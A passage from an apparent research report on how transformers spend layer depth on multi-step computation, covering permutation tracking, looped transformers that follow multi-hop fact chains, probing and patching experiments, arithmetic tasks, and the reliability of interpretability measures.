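The number of layers needed grows linearly with the length of the sequence in the first row and logarithmically in the second.

In the trained models, the share rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected for the associative scan. The patching experiment described earlier, in which restored information moved forward by doubling distances, always gave the same classification of a model as the probes. This agreement is useful because the two methods can fail for different reasons.

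The associative scan is deeper than necessary for three objects, because a circuit of constant depth can track them by counting swaps and rotations separately. Tracking five objects requires a depth that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Yet Li, Guo and Andreas found no model that used a fully parallel method, even for three objects. A model can therefore use more depth than its task requires, even when it solves the task perfectly.

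The task also does not determine which method a model learns. Changing only the order of the training data could switch a model between the plain scan and the version described earlier with a parallel odd-or-even shortcut. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan and untrained ones the shortcut version, while GPT-2 models split about evenly. Training a model first to predict only odd or even made it more likely to learn the shortcut version.

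### How many hops fit into one loop

Looped transformers make it easier to measure how much depth a hop uses because every loop applies the same layers. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) defines effective recurrent depth as the number of layers in the repeated block times the number of loops. In this report's terms, this is available depth, counted in layers.

Kohli and colleagues trained models that repeatedly apply a four-layer block to follow chains of facts stored in their weights. They introduced longer chains only after a model had learned shorter ones. A model with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one with eight loops learned up to 16. Running the eight-loop model for more loops than in training let it solve chains of up to 24 hops, though too many loops made its predictions worse. Its weights had not changed, so the number of loops had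 been limiting it.

In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) probed these models for the first ten intermediate entities of 20-hop chains. The entities became readable in order over six loops. The length of chain that the model can solve grew in similar steps, with each further loop adding two or three hops in the model trained with six loops. On ten-hop chains, the probes could typically read one entity after the first loop, three after the second, five or six after the third and eight after the fourth.

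Two or three hops per four-layer loop is 1.3 to 2 layers per hop. A patching experiment supports this estimate. Massoli and colleagues took the furthest entity the model had reached and replaced only the part of its vector that a probe uses to tell entities apart. One loop later, the next two entities in the chain had changed to match in 81% to 98% of cases. The third had changed in 31% to 71% of cases, and the fourth was essentially unaffected. One pass through the block can therefore perform two dependent lookups, and sometimes three.

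Intervening between the second and fifth loops also changed the final answer to match the new entity in 79% to 97% of cases. Changing the same number of random dimensions by the same amount produced that answer in only 10% to 21% of cases. In a further control, inserting a vector for the original entity, reached through different relations, left the original answer unchanged more than 99.5% of the time.

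The number of hops a model completes per loop can vary with its training and architecture, even on the same task. Massoli and colleagues also trained models with a varying number of loops. After learning 13-hop chains, these models needed seven loops to solve them, while models trained with a fixed number of loops needed six. Training the same varying-loop models on chains of up to 19 hops increased the number of hops they completed per loop. In the ring task, Sesodia and colleagues found that a two-layer block with 16 loops completed about one hop per loop in two of three training runs. An eight-layer block with four loops completed several hops in one loop.

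The models mostly visited the nodes one by one, although all the links of the ring are in the prompt and doubling the distance each round could cover eight hops in three rounds. The model with the two-layer block made every forward hop in turn even on a 12-hop question that four backward steps would answer. In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), the entities readable in a looped model also advanced by roughly one or two positions per loop, and continued past the 11 hops of the longest training chains.

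Le and colleagues suggest using tasks with a known number of reasoning steps and varying the number of loops and the number of token positions separately, to distinguish the effect of extra loops from the effect of extra room for parallel work.

### One lookup that takes 11 layers or 74

The staircase could give the impression that the layer at which a result becomes readable is a good clock. Another experiment by Massoli and colleagues shows how far training can shift that clock. They trained looped models on the biographies of up to 100,000 invented people, then measured how much each loop reveals about a single fact, such as someone's birth city:

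$$M(t) = \log_2 K - \mathrm{CE}(t)$$

$K$ is the number of possible values, and $\mathrm{CE}(t)$ is the readout's average prediction error after loop $t$, in bits. With 200 possible cities, $M$ is 0 if the readout does no better than guessing and 7.64 if it always predicts the right city with certainty.

When a model with an 11-layer block and eight loops had learned 100,000 biographies, the readable information about a fact took 6.7 loops, or about 74 layers, to reach 95% of its final value. With 20,000 biographies, it took about four loops. The researchers then trained a version that had to predict the fact after every loop, with a separate normalization step for each. In this version, almost all the information was readable after the first loop, or 11 layers, and the final value was nearly the same. Both versions perform one lookup, so the task doesn't require the slow version's extra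 loops. The slow version might use a longer chain of steps, or its layers might add up evidence in parallel.

The opposite distortion occurs in ordinary transformers. Sesodia and colleagues compared a four-layer block that runs eight times with a 32-layer model that has separate weights for each layer. On four-hop questions, a linear probe could read successive nodes a few layers apart in the looped model, which reached the answer by layer 16. The 32-layer model never solved the task when trained the same way, but it succeeded in four of five runs with a lower learning rate. In one of these runs, the three intermediate nodes and the answer all became readable between layers 26 and 30, and none was readable earlier. Those few layers may have done all the computation, or earlier layers may have done some of it in a form the probe can't read. At the original learning rate, the 32-layer model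 solved the task in two of five runs when training also rewarded predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24. The nodes then became readable in sequence, as in the looped model, but at uneven intervals.

### Arithmetic learned from scratch and by fine-tuning

Csordás and colleagues compared models on the arithmetic problems in DeepMind Math, a set of computer-generated exercises whose expressions have a known structure. They trained two kinds of model from scratch, an ordinary transformer and MoEUT, which reuses the same layers several times. They trained some versions to predict the whole text and others to predict only the answers.

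Erasing tokens showed that the models trained from scratch used more depth for later operations. The pattern was clearest in MoEUT, especially when trained only on the answers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that random questions are impossible to predict and that trying to predict them takes up capacity. Training only on answers also improved accuracy on problems longer than those in training. On one set of long multiplications and divisions, MoEUT's accuracy rose from 36% to 63% and the ordinary transformer's from 41% to 48%.

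Most examples from the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B showed no such pattern. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning may not be enough to change how a pretrained model computes. But fully fine-tuned models learned to use more depth on family stories, so this conclusion doesn't hold for every task and training procedure.

In the models trained from scratch, tokens for later operations may matter until deeper layers only because they are closer to the answer. An expression such as 5 × (3 + 4) would distinguish between the two explanations, because the 5 comes first in the text but the model can't use it until it has added the other numbers.

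### Which measures find the chain

Patching a single intermediate result recovers the known structure best. It showed the order of the lookups in the four-hop model and measured the number of dependent lookups per loop in the looped one. Its success depends on what the experimenter copies. In the ring task, inserting the state from a question with a different starting node on the same ring usually made the model finish that question's walk. Sesodia and colleagues then ran a stricter test with a state from a *different* ring. If that state held only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along the ring in the question it was answering. It did so in only one of five training runs, so in most runs the copied state probably also contained information about the old ring, or represented the node in a form that the model couldn't use with the new ring.

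Trained probes usually find the steps in the right order, but they can miss some. One looped model on the ring task answered eight-hop questions correctly even though probes could never read hops 2 to 7. The logit lens is less reliable. It followed every hop in only one training run for each number of loops, while probes succeeded in most runs on four-hop questions. Massoli and colleagues also found that, at the answer position, their models' output layer almost never ranked the early intermediate entities first, although probes at other positions could read them. None of these studies tests minimal paths, the deep-thinking ratio or $D_{\text{eff}}$ on a task with known steps.

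Using trained models as test cases is also partly circular, because the experimenter knows which steps the task contains but has to infer from probes and patching which ones the model performs. This inference is fairly safe when two methods with different weaknesses give the same result, as they do on permutations. But if a probe finds nothing until layer 26, the experimenter can't tell from the known task whether the probe or the expectation is wrong.

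A measure that works on these models may still fail on a general one. The looped models that follow chains of stored facts use their layers for little else. They have a vocabulary of 217 tokens, and each entity is a single token with a fixed role. A general model must also use its layers to write ordinary text, may store a fact in several forms, and can often guess an answer from a direct association. It may also not have learned the chain that the measure detects well. The four-hop model needed an eighth of all possible questions as training examples, and ordinary text contains a far smaller share of the possible combinations of real facts.

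An earlier study used the logit lens on Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model with general pretraining, and found little evidence that it performs successive reasoning steps in successive loops. Sesodia and colleagues point out that the logit lens often missed the steps in their own models, and that Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops on text that has no correct intermediate result at each step. The lack of evidence could therefore reflect a limit of the logit lens or the way Huginn computes.
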